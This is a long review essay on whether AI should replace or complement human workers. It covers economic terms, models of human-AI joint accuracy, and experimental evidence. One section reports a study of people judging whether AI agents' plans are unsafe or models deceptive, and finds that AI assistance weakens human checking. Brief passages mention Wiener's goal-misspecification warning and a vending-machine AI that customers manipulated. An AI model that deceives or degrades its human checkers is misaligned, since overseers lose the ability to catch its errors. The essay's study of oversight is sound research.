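# Should AI Compete with People or Complement Them?

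## What it means for AI to compete with people or complement them

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have tried both to build machines that match or exceed people at their work and to build machines that make people better at it. Which goal prevails affects how many workers firms need, what those workers earn, and who makes the decisions in a hospital, an office or a government. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), reports that 52 percent of US workers in a 2024 survey worried about how AI would affect their jobs.

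The debate is muddled because people use "complement" to mean three different things, and a system can provide any one of them without the others.

### Three meanings of "complement"

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical scans. In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) wrote that AI might read mammograms better than a radiologist but could not do the other twenty-six tasks that a US database of occupations lists for the job, such as comforting a worried patient or agreeing on a care plan with other doctors. The paper came out in January 2022, before ChatGPT, so it is a more reliable guide to the range of a radiologist's work than to which tasks machines still can't do.

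Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads mammograms. Someone who says it complements the radiologist might mean that the two together find cancers more accurately than either does alone. Researchers call this human-AI complementarity; a plainer name is joint advantage. An economist would more likely mean that the hospital wants more of the radiologist's work as the system gets cheaper. A medical regulator might only mean that the radiologist still makes the final diagnosis.

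AI can improve people's performance and leave the final decision to them, yet still reduce demand for their work. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are more accurate together than either is alone, the radiologist signs off every report, and each radiologist now gets through twice as many scans. If the number of scans stays the same, the hospital needs half as many hours of radiologists' time.

Now suppose the system is so accurate that radiologists who overrule it make the results worse on average, so the hospital lets it read scans alone. Screening becomes cheap, many more women come for it, and more of them need a biopsy and a doctor to talk to. Demand for radiologists goes up, even though they no longer decide what a scan shows and wouldn't make the readings more accurate if they did.

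A joint advantage can also remain when the person loses control of the decision. A hospital could let the system issue diagnoses and send a radiologist only the most unusual images, treating her reading as one more piece of data. Together they might be more accurate than either alone, even though she decides nothing. Conversely, a law could require her to sign every report even if signing takes ten seconds and doesn't improve accuracy. She would formally have the final say without any extra demand for her work, though a ten-second signature may not be a decision at all.

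In economic terms, the hours of human work that a task requires equal total output divided by output per hour. If a machine doubles output per hour, the hours rise only if customers want more than twice as much of the product. Jet engines greatly increased the passenger miles that one pilot could fly in an hour, but Brynjolfsson recounts that demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots than before. He adds that past performance guarantees nothing, and he is right, because the result depended on how many people wanted to fly, which the engine itself did not determine.

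### The terms of the dispute

Automation means a machine takes over a task a person used to do, as when software reads mammograms and no radiologist looks at them. Augmentation means a machine makes a person more capable at a task they still do, as a stethoscope does for a doctor. A machine is an economic substitute for human work if making the machine cheaper lowers demand for that work. For instance, cheaper self-checkout tills may lead a shop to hire fewer cashiers. A machine is an economic complement if making it cheaper raises demand for the human work, as jet engines did for pilots.

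Whether AI automates or augments a task is a separate question from whether it substitutes for or complements workers in the market. Brynjolfsson conflates the two when he writes that humans and machines are complements whenever AI augments human capabilities. That may often be true, but it isn't true by definition. If AI halves the hours a hospital needs for reading scans, it has augmented the radiologists and also cut the hospital's demand for them. Acemoglu and colleagues are more careful. They sort technological change into five types and count only one as unambiguously good for workers, the creation of new tasks that require new expertise.

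Whether AI competes with people or complements them also depends on what one counts as the task. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI products for aircraft mechanics, an occupation that employed 161,000 people in the United States in 2024 at a median pay of $79,000. The first puts cameras, microphones and thermal sensors on a technician's hard hat and gives instructions so complete that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow them. The second takes in a qualified mechanic's photographs, diagnostic data and field notes, asks further questions, and recommends tests and procedures, which the mechanic has the experience to judge. A person does the physical work in both cases, but the first product automates the diagnosis, which is the part that required training and federal certification. An airline that owned it would have little reason to keep paying for either, even though it would still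 employ people to make the repairs.

Other terms describe how much a system does on its own initiative. A tool, such as a contractor's laser level, acts only when a person uses it and leaves the decisions to that person. A partner shares a task with a person, takes initiative within it, and adjusts to what the person knows and wants. A maintenance assistant would be a partner if it asked the mechanic for a missing reading and stopped explaining procedures she had already mastered. An autonomous agent pursues a goal through many steps without a person deciding each one, as a coding system does when it starts from a bug report and produces a tested fix. The same AI model can fill all three roles, depending on the software around it and the permissions its users grant.

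Human agency is people's capacity to form their own aims, judge for themselves and affect what happens, individually and together. A patient exercises it when she weighs the risks of an operation and turns it down. The term is unrelated to autonomous agents.

### Matching people as the goal

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the best-known statement of the first ambition in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he hoped that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years computers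 would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

Turing wanted a criterion for thinking, not a plan for the labour market, but by his criterion a machine succeeds by being like a person and gets no credit for anything a person can't do. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets a total that is wrong by 100. A machine that replied instantly and correctly would give itself away. Turing granted that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection very strong, but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine could play the game well anyway.

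Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed replacing Turing's conversational test with an "employment test", which measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He made the proposal in a 2005 article that Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes at length. His sample of jobs included paralegal, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard, and replied that "human-level" could mean nothing else, since humans do all of those things. In his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, he set the employment test beside Turing's and asked whether machines could do the same list of jobs.

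Nilsson's test measures the share of jobs that machines could take, whereas a machine could pass Turing's test without ever taking anyone's job. Nilsson also contrasted "strong AI", which aims at human-level ability, with "weak AI", which aims to help people. Brynjolfsson thinks it unsurprising that ambitious researchers flocked to strong AI, given its better name.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, goes further than Nilsson did. Acemoglu and colleagues quote its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires superior rather than acceptable performance and adds autonomy. Under a strict reading, a system that made every doctor twice as good but still needed the doctor would not qualify. However, the definition describes what a system can do, so a hospital could own such a system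 and use it only for advice, though it might not choose to.

### Extending people as the goal

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, had mixed feelings about automation. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he hoped that machines would free people from repetitive drudgery for more creative pursuits. But he also expected the demand for purely repetitive factory labour to end abruptly and for good, and he thought varied crops and changeable weather would only partly protect farm workers. Wiener belongs to the second tradition because of what he wanted for people, though the machines he described would replace workers, and the benefit would come from whatever those workers did next.

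Ten years later Wiener raised a different problem, in an article excerpted in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*. If a machine plans a war by the rules of a war game, and those rules define victory differently from what the country actually wants, the machine may well produce a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. On this view, somebody has to keep checking the goal as well as the result.

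In 1957 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six experiments to a common measure, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but most scientists would probably recognise the pattern. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) therefore proposed a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and deal with the very rare cases. Computers would run the simulations, plot the graphs, test the hypotheses against data and do the other routine work between decisions. Licklider distinguished this partnership from "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had aimed for full automation, fallen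 short, and kept people on to do whatever was left.

Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and he defended symbiosis as the best arrangement for the interim. One Air Force study group estimated that machines would begin doing militarily significant thinking in 1980. Licklider reckoned this would leave about fifteen years to use the partnership, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. His disagreement with the believers in machine intelligence was largely about dates, and an argument for collaboration that rests on what machines can't yet do gets weaker as machines improve.

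Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, made a case that depends less on the limits of computers. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) said his aim was to increase a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He described an architect at a screen three feet across, using a computer "clerk" to design a building on a hillside. The architect enters the walls and floors and views the result from any angle, and the clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart presented this as fiction to make the idea easier to picture, so it illustrates what he wanted but is not evidence that it would work.

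Engelbart held that, besides their native abilities, people get their intellectual power from physical artifacts, language, methods of working, and training. He thought all four should be improved together with the trained person, since a better artifact helps only so much if the methods and training stay the same. He also thought that intelligence was unlikely to be what limits a person's effectiveness, so there was a great deal of room to improve it without building a mind to rival ours.

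Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) revive the case for complementing people in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* They see little reason to replicate human intelligence when humans are not in short supply, and would rather have AI make up for human weaknesses. They want systems that are colleagues as well as tools, able to recognise when they can't solve a problem alone and to ask the right person or machine for help. Their point about supply is weaker for specific skills, which can be scarce even when people are plentiful. A town that can't find a radiologist, for example, could use a machine that does a radiologist's job.

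### The dispute in late 2026

AI systems can now do a good deal of what Licklider and Engelbart could only describe. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, a modern system can take in the complete sensor logs of a building's heating and cooling, or months of one patient's vital signs, then answer questions and lay out the data for the person deciding. They think AI is likely to automate many core roles in customer service, translation, coding and medical diagnosis. Developers have given software the most attention because, as Unger and Narayanan explain in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), public code repositories preserve every step of how programmers build a program, while law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable record to train on. Coding agents therefore write source code that an engineer can read and change. In other fields, systems mostly deliver a finished product and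 show little of how they arrived at it, and some are so slow that using them is closer to delegating than to talking. AI systems also still fail in silly ways when left alone. Acemoglu and colleagues mention one running a vending machine, which customers persuaded to give away PlayStations and stock live fish. In February, they judged the core work of teachers, health workers and crafts workers ill-suited to full automation "at least at present", but that was eight months ago, and the field changes quickly.

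Unger and Narayanan ask how far AI is purely a project of automating human labour, and they describe Silicon Valley's answer as "almost entirely". They think too much research goes into automation and too little into collaboration, though they don't oppose automation in general. Whether they are right depends on several questions that people tend to argue about all at once.

One argument for AI that complements people is practical. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an automation tool must work almost flawlessly nearly all the time, while a collaboration tool can be useful even if it is quite fallible, because the expert using it supplies the judgement it lacks. This is a good argument as long as systems remain unreliable and experts can spot their errors. If either condition fails, so does the case for what Licklider called the interim, the period in which people and computers achieve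 the most by working together.

To compare the economic value of automation and augmentation, Brynjolfsson imagines that the mythical Dædalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to repairing carts. The Greeks would have had endless leisure, but they would still have used clay pots and treated illness with bloodletting, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. The example assumes that machines can only repeat existing jobs, so it doesn't apply to machines that could also invent new goods and services. Brynjolfsson also claims, independently of this example, that firms automate too much even where augmentation would create more value, because swapping a machine into an existing task is easier than redesigning the business.

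Who has control depends partly on who signs the radiology report, but also on who chose the AI system, who set its goal, and whether the people affected by it had a say. A hospital could put a doctor in charge of every scan and still give patients and staff no influence over the choice of system or its goal.

The last question is who holds power, and Brynjolfsson is most persuasive here. Workers can bargain because much of the knowledge a business needs is in their heads, where no employer can own it. Once that knowledge is in a machine, someone can own it, sell it and concentrate it. Everyone could in principle share the wealth of a fully automated economy, but the recipients would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines and have little to bargain with if it ran out. He calls this the Turing Trap. Because of this argument, even someone convinced that machines will soon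 outperform every human-machine pair could want people to remain necessary.

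## When a person and a machine together do better than either alone

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition for a joint advantage as an inequality:

L(pair) < min{L(person), L(machine)}

Here L is the loss, a number that measures how far a set of answers is from the truth. For yes-or-no questions, it can be the number of wrong answers. The test is pass or fail, so a pair that makes one fewer error in 10,000 cases passes, as does a pair that halves the errors.

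Many studies use an easier test, which is whether the person does better with the machine than without it. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that if the machine is more accurate than the person, the person can pass this test by accepting whatever it recommends. That may benefit a patient or a customer, but it doesn't justify keeping a person involved unless law or ethics requires it.

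### Different errors, and knowing whom to trust

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each read the same 1,000 scans and say whether each one shows a tumour. The radiologist gets 200 wrong and the AI gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to misread the scans the radiologist misreads than the rest, they are both wrong on 20 scans. That leaves 180 scans on which only the AI is right and 80 on which only the radiologist is right.

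The radiologist then sees the AI's answers and makes the final decision. When the two agree she has nothing to decide, so the 20 shared errors stay. Let a be the share of the 180 scans on which she rightly follows the AI, and b the share of the 80 on which she wrongly follows it. The number of errors the pair makes is

20 + 180(1 − a) + 80b

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, the total is 20 + 18 + 40 = 78 errors, fewer than the AI's 100 or her own 200. She corrects 40 of the AI's errors and adds 18 of her own.

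This works only because they make mistakes on different scans. If all 100 of the AI's errors were among her 200, she would never be right when it was wrong, and no way of choosing between their answers could bring the total below 100.

She also has to know whether to trust herself or the AI on a particular scan. Suppose she can't tell, and follows the AI in the same share p of their disagreements whether it is right or wrong. The total is then 200 − 100p, which is lowest when p is 1. So the best she can do is always copy the AI, which makes the pair exactly as good as the AI alone.

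Suppose a new version of the AI makes only 20 errors. The radiologist and the AI are both wrong on 4 scans, only the AI is right on 196, and only the radiologist is right on 16. If her habits stay the same, the pair makes 4 + 19.6 + 8 errors, or about 32, which is worse than the AI's 20. This is because she now has far fewer AI errors to catch and slightly more chances to overrule it wrongly. To match the AI while still missing half of its errors, she would have to follow it on about 96 percent of the scans where it is right and she is wrong, up from 90 percent.

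The simplest way to combine two answers is to choose one, but a pair can also gain when their answers agree. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1 percent of those who don't. Because the disease is rare, a flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5 percent chance that the patient is ill. If their errors are independent and both flag the same patient, the chance is 83.1 percent. A doctor who needed to be fairly sure before starting a risky treatment could never start it on her own evidence or the AI's alone, but could if both flagged the patient.

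### What happens as the machine improves

Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of how joint advantage changes as AI gets better. In the model, a person has to estimate something uncertain, such as how severe a patient's illness is. There are many clues, each slightly unreliable. The person has some and the AI has some, and a more capable AI has more. The overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If an AI bases its advice on ten test results and the doctor has already taken six of them into account, the overlap is 0.6.

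The person in the model makes one mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. She treats the AI's advice as if it were independent of what she already knows. When she and the AI use the same X-ray, she counts it twice and takes their agreement as confirmation. If she allowed correctly for the overlap, seeing the AI's advice would never make her do worse, and the AI alone would never do better than the two of them together.

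Let H be the amount of information the person has, A the amount the AI has, and P the amount that anyone would have before looking at the case. The model measures each as a precision, which goes up as the remaining uncertainty goes down. Write T for the sum P + H + A. The expected squared errors are then:

- person alone: 1/(P + H)
- AI alone: 1/(P + A)
- person with the AI's advice: 1/T + 2λA/T²

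If the two sets of clues were independent, the person with the AI's advice would have an expected error of 1/T. The overlap adds 2λA/T² to that error, partly because the AI's advice gives her less new information and partly because she counts some clues twice.

Comparing these errors gives two thresholds of AI capability. Above the augmentation threshold, (P + H)(2λ − 1), the AI's advice makes the person better than she is alone. If the overlap λ is at most half, this threshold is zero or negative, so even a weak AI helps. Above the automation threshold, the AI does better alone than with her. The two together do better than either alone only when the AI's capability is between these thresholds. The table shows both thresholds when P and H each equal 1, the values Amin and colleagues use in their charts.

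| Overlap (λ) | AI's advice helps when A is above | AI alone is best when A is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 2.56 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More overlap raises the augmentation threshold and lowers the automation threshold, until they meet at 0.75 and there is no longer a range in which the person and the AI should work together. Beyond that point, the person should work alone until the AI is better than she is, and then the AI should work alone.

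Amin and colleagues call automation "inevitable" as AI improves unless people get better at using it, but that word is too strong even for their own model.

Limited access to clues can keep an AI from doing better without its human partner. Suppose half of what a doctor knows comes from observations no machine can reach, and she already has a quarter of the clues the AI can reach. If her information is set at 1, the AI's can rise to at most 2, short of the 2.56 it would need to do better without her. The overlap between what the two know can change if the AI gets new sensors or the doctor turns her attention to other things. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss, which would require the AI to have some model of what its partner knows.

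Chess is the best-known case of a machine passing the automation threshold. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed entrants to use any computer help. Teams of people and chess engines beat engines playing alone, and the winners were two American amateurs with three ordinary computers, who finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the amateurs' skill at directing their computers. Over the next decade or so, engines became so strong that a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake, and the teams lost their advantage over engines playing alone, though there is no agreed date for the change. Chess is an unfavourable case for people because the player and the engine have the same information about the position, whereas a doctor who has examined a patient may have information the AI lacks.

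The person in this model knows how good the AI is but forgets that its evidence overlaps with hers. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't know how accurate the AI is. For example, a scientist can easily ask a language model to forecast the results of many experiments, but she has to run the experiments to learn how accurate the forecasts were. Byun and Wilder ask when she can use the AI's forecasts in a way guaranteed to improve on her own forecasts, for every level of AI accuracy she considers possible.

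She can do so if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relation to the truth and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. If the errors are positively correlated, so that the AI tends to guess too high when she does, the guarantee holds only if

γ < δ × (the share of the variation in her forecasts that is noise)

where γ is the largest amount of shared error she considers possible and δ is the weakest relation between the AI's forecasts and the truth that she considers possible. The more their errors resemble each other, the better the AI has to be and the worse she has to be. At that point she is using the AI mainly because her own forecasts are poor, which Byun and Wilder describe as a move towards automation. Their guarantee is also only that she will do better than she would alone, so under this kind of uncertainty even the easier test is hard to be sure of passing.

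Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models, which OpenAI released in 2025. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions drawn from prediction markets and economic and other time series, and 0.22 on forecasts of 43 social-science survey experiments. Of several prompts meant to make the AI think differently from people, only one turned the correlation negative, and only on the survey experiments. It told the AI to reason as a contrarian. The AI's own forecasts got worse (mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351), but the combined forecasts got slightly better (error fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049). A developer who judged prompts by the AI's accuracy alone would have rejected the one that produced better combined forecasts.

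### What experiments found up to 2023

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early review of the evidence. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate comparisons. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, the review uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

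People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, the experimenters would have got better results by using only the better of the two.

The results differed greatly by kind of task. Combining people with AI led to a loss when they chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and a gain when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creative tasks rested on only 34 comparisons and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work usually includes routine parts that the AI can do while the person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI both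 did the whole task, and then the person chose. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for two tasks on which the AI was 73 percent accurate. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was 4 points below the AI alone. If people's errors on the hotel reviews were independent of the AI's, someone who always knew which answer to trust would have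 scored about 88 percent. People probably couldn't do this because they were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and judging the AI's answers required much the same skill.

Radiology produced a well-known example of people misusing good advice. In *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues reported an experiment that varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient. The context improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently help and in some circumstances made the diagnoses worse. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and ignored the overlap between the two. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to assign each case to a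 radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

Most of the AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues covered were not generative, and both studies predate the models that doctors and office workers use today.

### Whether newer systems changed the result

The result has not changed much so far. The same research group has since produced *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review that updates itself as new studies appear. It covers 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people alone, and finds a benefit of g = 0.53, close to the earlier 0.64. Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone. In those, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The loss is larger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap, so this is not good evidence that people and AI are getting worse at working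 together. Over 90 percent of the comparisons could not have shown whether the combination did better than either alone, because nobody measured what the AI could do without help.

Medical trials with language models show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model got a median score of 76 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, against 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access got almost nothing from a much better source of answers. We can't tell from the scores whether they asked it the wrong questions or didn't believe its answers.

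*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomised study, estimated that the odds of success were 24 percent higher for physicians with the AI than for the AI alone. The confidence interval ran from 55 percent lower to more than three times as high, so adding a physician could help a lot or do a lot of harm.

Joint gains have held up better in creating things than in making decisions. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026) reports how 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. About 85 percent of the scores for AI drafts revised by a physician were 4 or higher, compared with 65 percent for texts by physicians alone and 53 percent for texts by AI alone. This meets the strict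 definition of a joint advantage, because the combination did better than either alone. But the study used invented scenarios at a single hospital, and high ratings from professionals don't prove that a frightened family would understand the explanations.

A more hopeful reading of the poor results on decisions is that experimenters rarely gave people a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had reviewed. A typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the papers included any feedback on which answers were correct. Without that feedback, a radiologist could not learn when the AI was reliable, and so could not raise a or lower b in the worked example.

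When participants got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the person and the AI together tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30). When participants got explanations without feedback, the pair did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). One plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who never learns that it was wrong. The positive result comes from only 24 comparisons, though, and its confidence interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways too. Feedback is also harder to provide in practice. A doctor may not learn the right diagnosis for months, and by then may be using a different version of the AI.

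### People as a check on AI

Whether people and AI judge better together than alone matters a great deal for supervising AI systems, because developers use human judgements to train the systems and to catch harmful behaviour. Shi, Christ and colleagues tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). They collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from 416 people recruited online. The questions included whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, a model was being deceptive, or a factual claim was true. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three people.

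The human groups were right on 62.5 percent of the questions, and Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, was right on 65.3 percent. Out of every 1,000 questions, only the AI was right on 155, only the people were right on 127, and both were wrong on 220. People and AI shared more errors than chance would produce, since independent errors would have left both wrong on about 130. Even so, someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right 78 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues also found, on questions they held back for testing, that pairing people with an AI had more potential than pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini, because the two models' errors were more alike. This is some of the best evidence that people still contribute something a second AI would not.

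Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of AI assistance. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 percent to 61.7 percent with Sonnet's three answers and 64.5 percent when Gemini split up the question.

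With assistance, people's answers became more like the AI's. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the human groups' accuracy fell from 36.7 percent to 20.6 percent with its assistance. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 percent to 21.8 percent. Accuracy rose on the questions that the AI got right. In terms of the worked example, people followed both good and bad advice more often, which is a bad result when their job is to catch the AI's errors. People working alone correctly judged 89.7 percent of one set of unsafe plans, compared with 81.2 percent when they had the three answers and 84.9 percent when they had the divided questions.

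The details suggest why. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the correct one was also on the list, people chose the correct one only 11 percent of the time on a set of questions about lying and 16 percent on a set about emotional conversations. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of adding to it.

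Shi and colleagues also tried leaving people unassisted and having software choose between the human answer and the AI's, usually by comparing how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and other settings, even the best rule for each combination, picked with hindsight, averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. The main problem was that confidence only weakly predicted which answer was right. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were compared, its stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73 percent of the time, whereas guessing would give 50 percent. For the human groups, whose confidence was measured by how much they agreed, the figure was 64 percent.

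This evidence has limits. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which AI did badly, so people had more to correct than they would in most work. The people were not specialists, and the researchers caution that their comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the changes. They suggest asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, or showing them evidence without a verdict. Either might preserve the independent judgement that makes a person useful as a check, but nobody has yet shown that either works on these tasks.

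### A track record rather than a score

Joint advantage may be the wrong goal if it is this hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues accept much of the criticism of it. Researchers can calculate joint advantage only after they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI about the patient in front of her. A person and a machine can also have a joint advantage while performing terribly, as long as each would have done worse alone. The pair may do better on average but worse for some group of patients, and the calculation leaves out the time and effort the gain required.

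They defend it as evidence instead. They start from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. They treat the doctor, the AI and the rules for consulting it as a single process. A patient usually can't check a diagnosis herself, but she can reasonably accept it if the process behind it is reliable. A history of joint advantage on similar cases is a strong sign of reliability, because it shows that the process would have done worse with only the doctor or only the AI.

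On this view, a joint advantage is neither necessary for reliability nor enough to guarantee it. A doctor who always deferred to an AI that never made mistakes would be perfectly reliable, even though the pair could not do better than the AI alone. A pair with a good record might still be unsafe if nobody had tested it on patients from other hospitals or trained new doctors to use the AI. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want hospitals to consider the record alongside other evidence, including their own procedures for monitoring errors and managing updates to the AI.

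A track record can stop being accurate when the AI is updated. In the worked example, the new AI turned a joint advantage into a loss even though the radiologist worked exactly as before, so the old record would have misled a patient about the new pair. The radiologist's own accuracy may also change if she gets out of practice. To keep the record current, a hospital would have to measure the AI alone, its doctors alone and the two together each time it installed a new version. Doctors would have to read some scans without help and record their answers before seeing the AI's.

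## Social competence: what a machine needs to work with people

A person and a machine do better together than apart only if they make different mistakes and can tell when to rely on each other. Human colleagues work out when to rely on each other by inferring what the others know and want, keeping a shared understanding of the job, asking when they are unsure, and clearing up confusion when something goes wrong. Some researchers argue that AI needs the same social abilities, and that the field neglected them because it aimed to build machines that could work alone.

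### Interdependence instead of autonomy

Justine Cassell, an AI researcher trained in linguistics and psychology, argues in *Artificial Intelligence for a Social World* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019) that people depend on each other, so making machines "as autonomous as humans" was a confused goal from the start. She blames the way the field tells its history. Histories of AI usually begin with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where eleven men set out to describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Cassell would rather begin with the Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953, where psychiatrists, anthropologists and mathematicians discussed how a speaker and a listener react to each other and work as a unit. She is right that people depend on each other, but her history is slightly too simple, since Licklider and Engelbart were designing partnerships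 between people and computers within a few years of Dartmouth.

Cassell builds "virtual peers", animated children on a screen that talk and gesture with a real child. She can make two that differ in only one respect, which allows experiments that nobody could run with real classmates. Her doctoral student Samantha Finkelstein used a pair to study dialect in Pittsburgh schools. One virtual child spoke only mainstream school English. The other brainstormed about a science task in African American vernacular English, then switched to school English to practise presenting the results to the teacher. Over five weeks, the children who worked with the dialect-switching peer did more of what their teachers wanted, such as forming hypotheses and citing evidence. The gain was larger for weaker readers. The children felt more rapport with that peer, and rapport predicted the improvement. Further analysis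 suggested that the dialect itself was not responsible.

Rapport, the sense of being in sync with someone, takes different forms in different relationships. When Cassell and her colleagues re-examined recordings of teenagers tutoring each other in algebra, teasing and insults were associated with more learning among friends and less among strangers. Strangers did better when the tutor softened the advice, as in "you kinda might want to add 5 on both sides". Cassell's group then built a virtual algebra tutor that estimates rapport every 30 seconds to decide whether to hedge, joke or admit to finding the problem hard too. About 60 students each worked with one of three versions. Preliminary results suggested that they learned more from the adaptive version, especially about principles, but a larger trial is needed to confirm this.

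The magazine printed a favourable response, *Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the chief technology officer of a language-technology consultancy, who agreed that autonomy is a distraction. The response gives two examples of collaborative systems: a spoken guide that helps astronauts through procedures on the International Space Station, and a coach built into sports glasses for runners and cyclists. But AI that complements one person can easily substitute for another. The astronauts' guide acts like a human assistant because the station is short of staff, the glasses do some of what a coach does, and a virtual peer takes the place of a classmate.

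### What a shared plan requires

Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, came to a similar view through her work on dialogue. In the talk *Designing AI to Complement Humanity*, she jokes that people can already produce human intelligence by having children. She sees little point in copying something so available and limited, and thinks designers should plan for people from the beginning, because almost every system will have to deal with them. Even a fully self-driving car has to share the road with pedestrians and cyclists. A partly self-driving car must also give its driver enough time to understand the situation when it hands back control.

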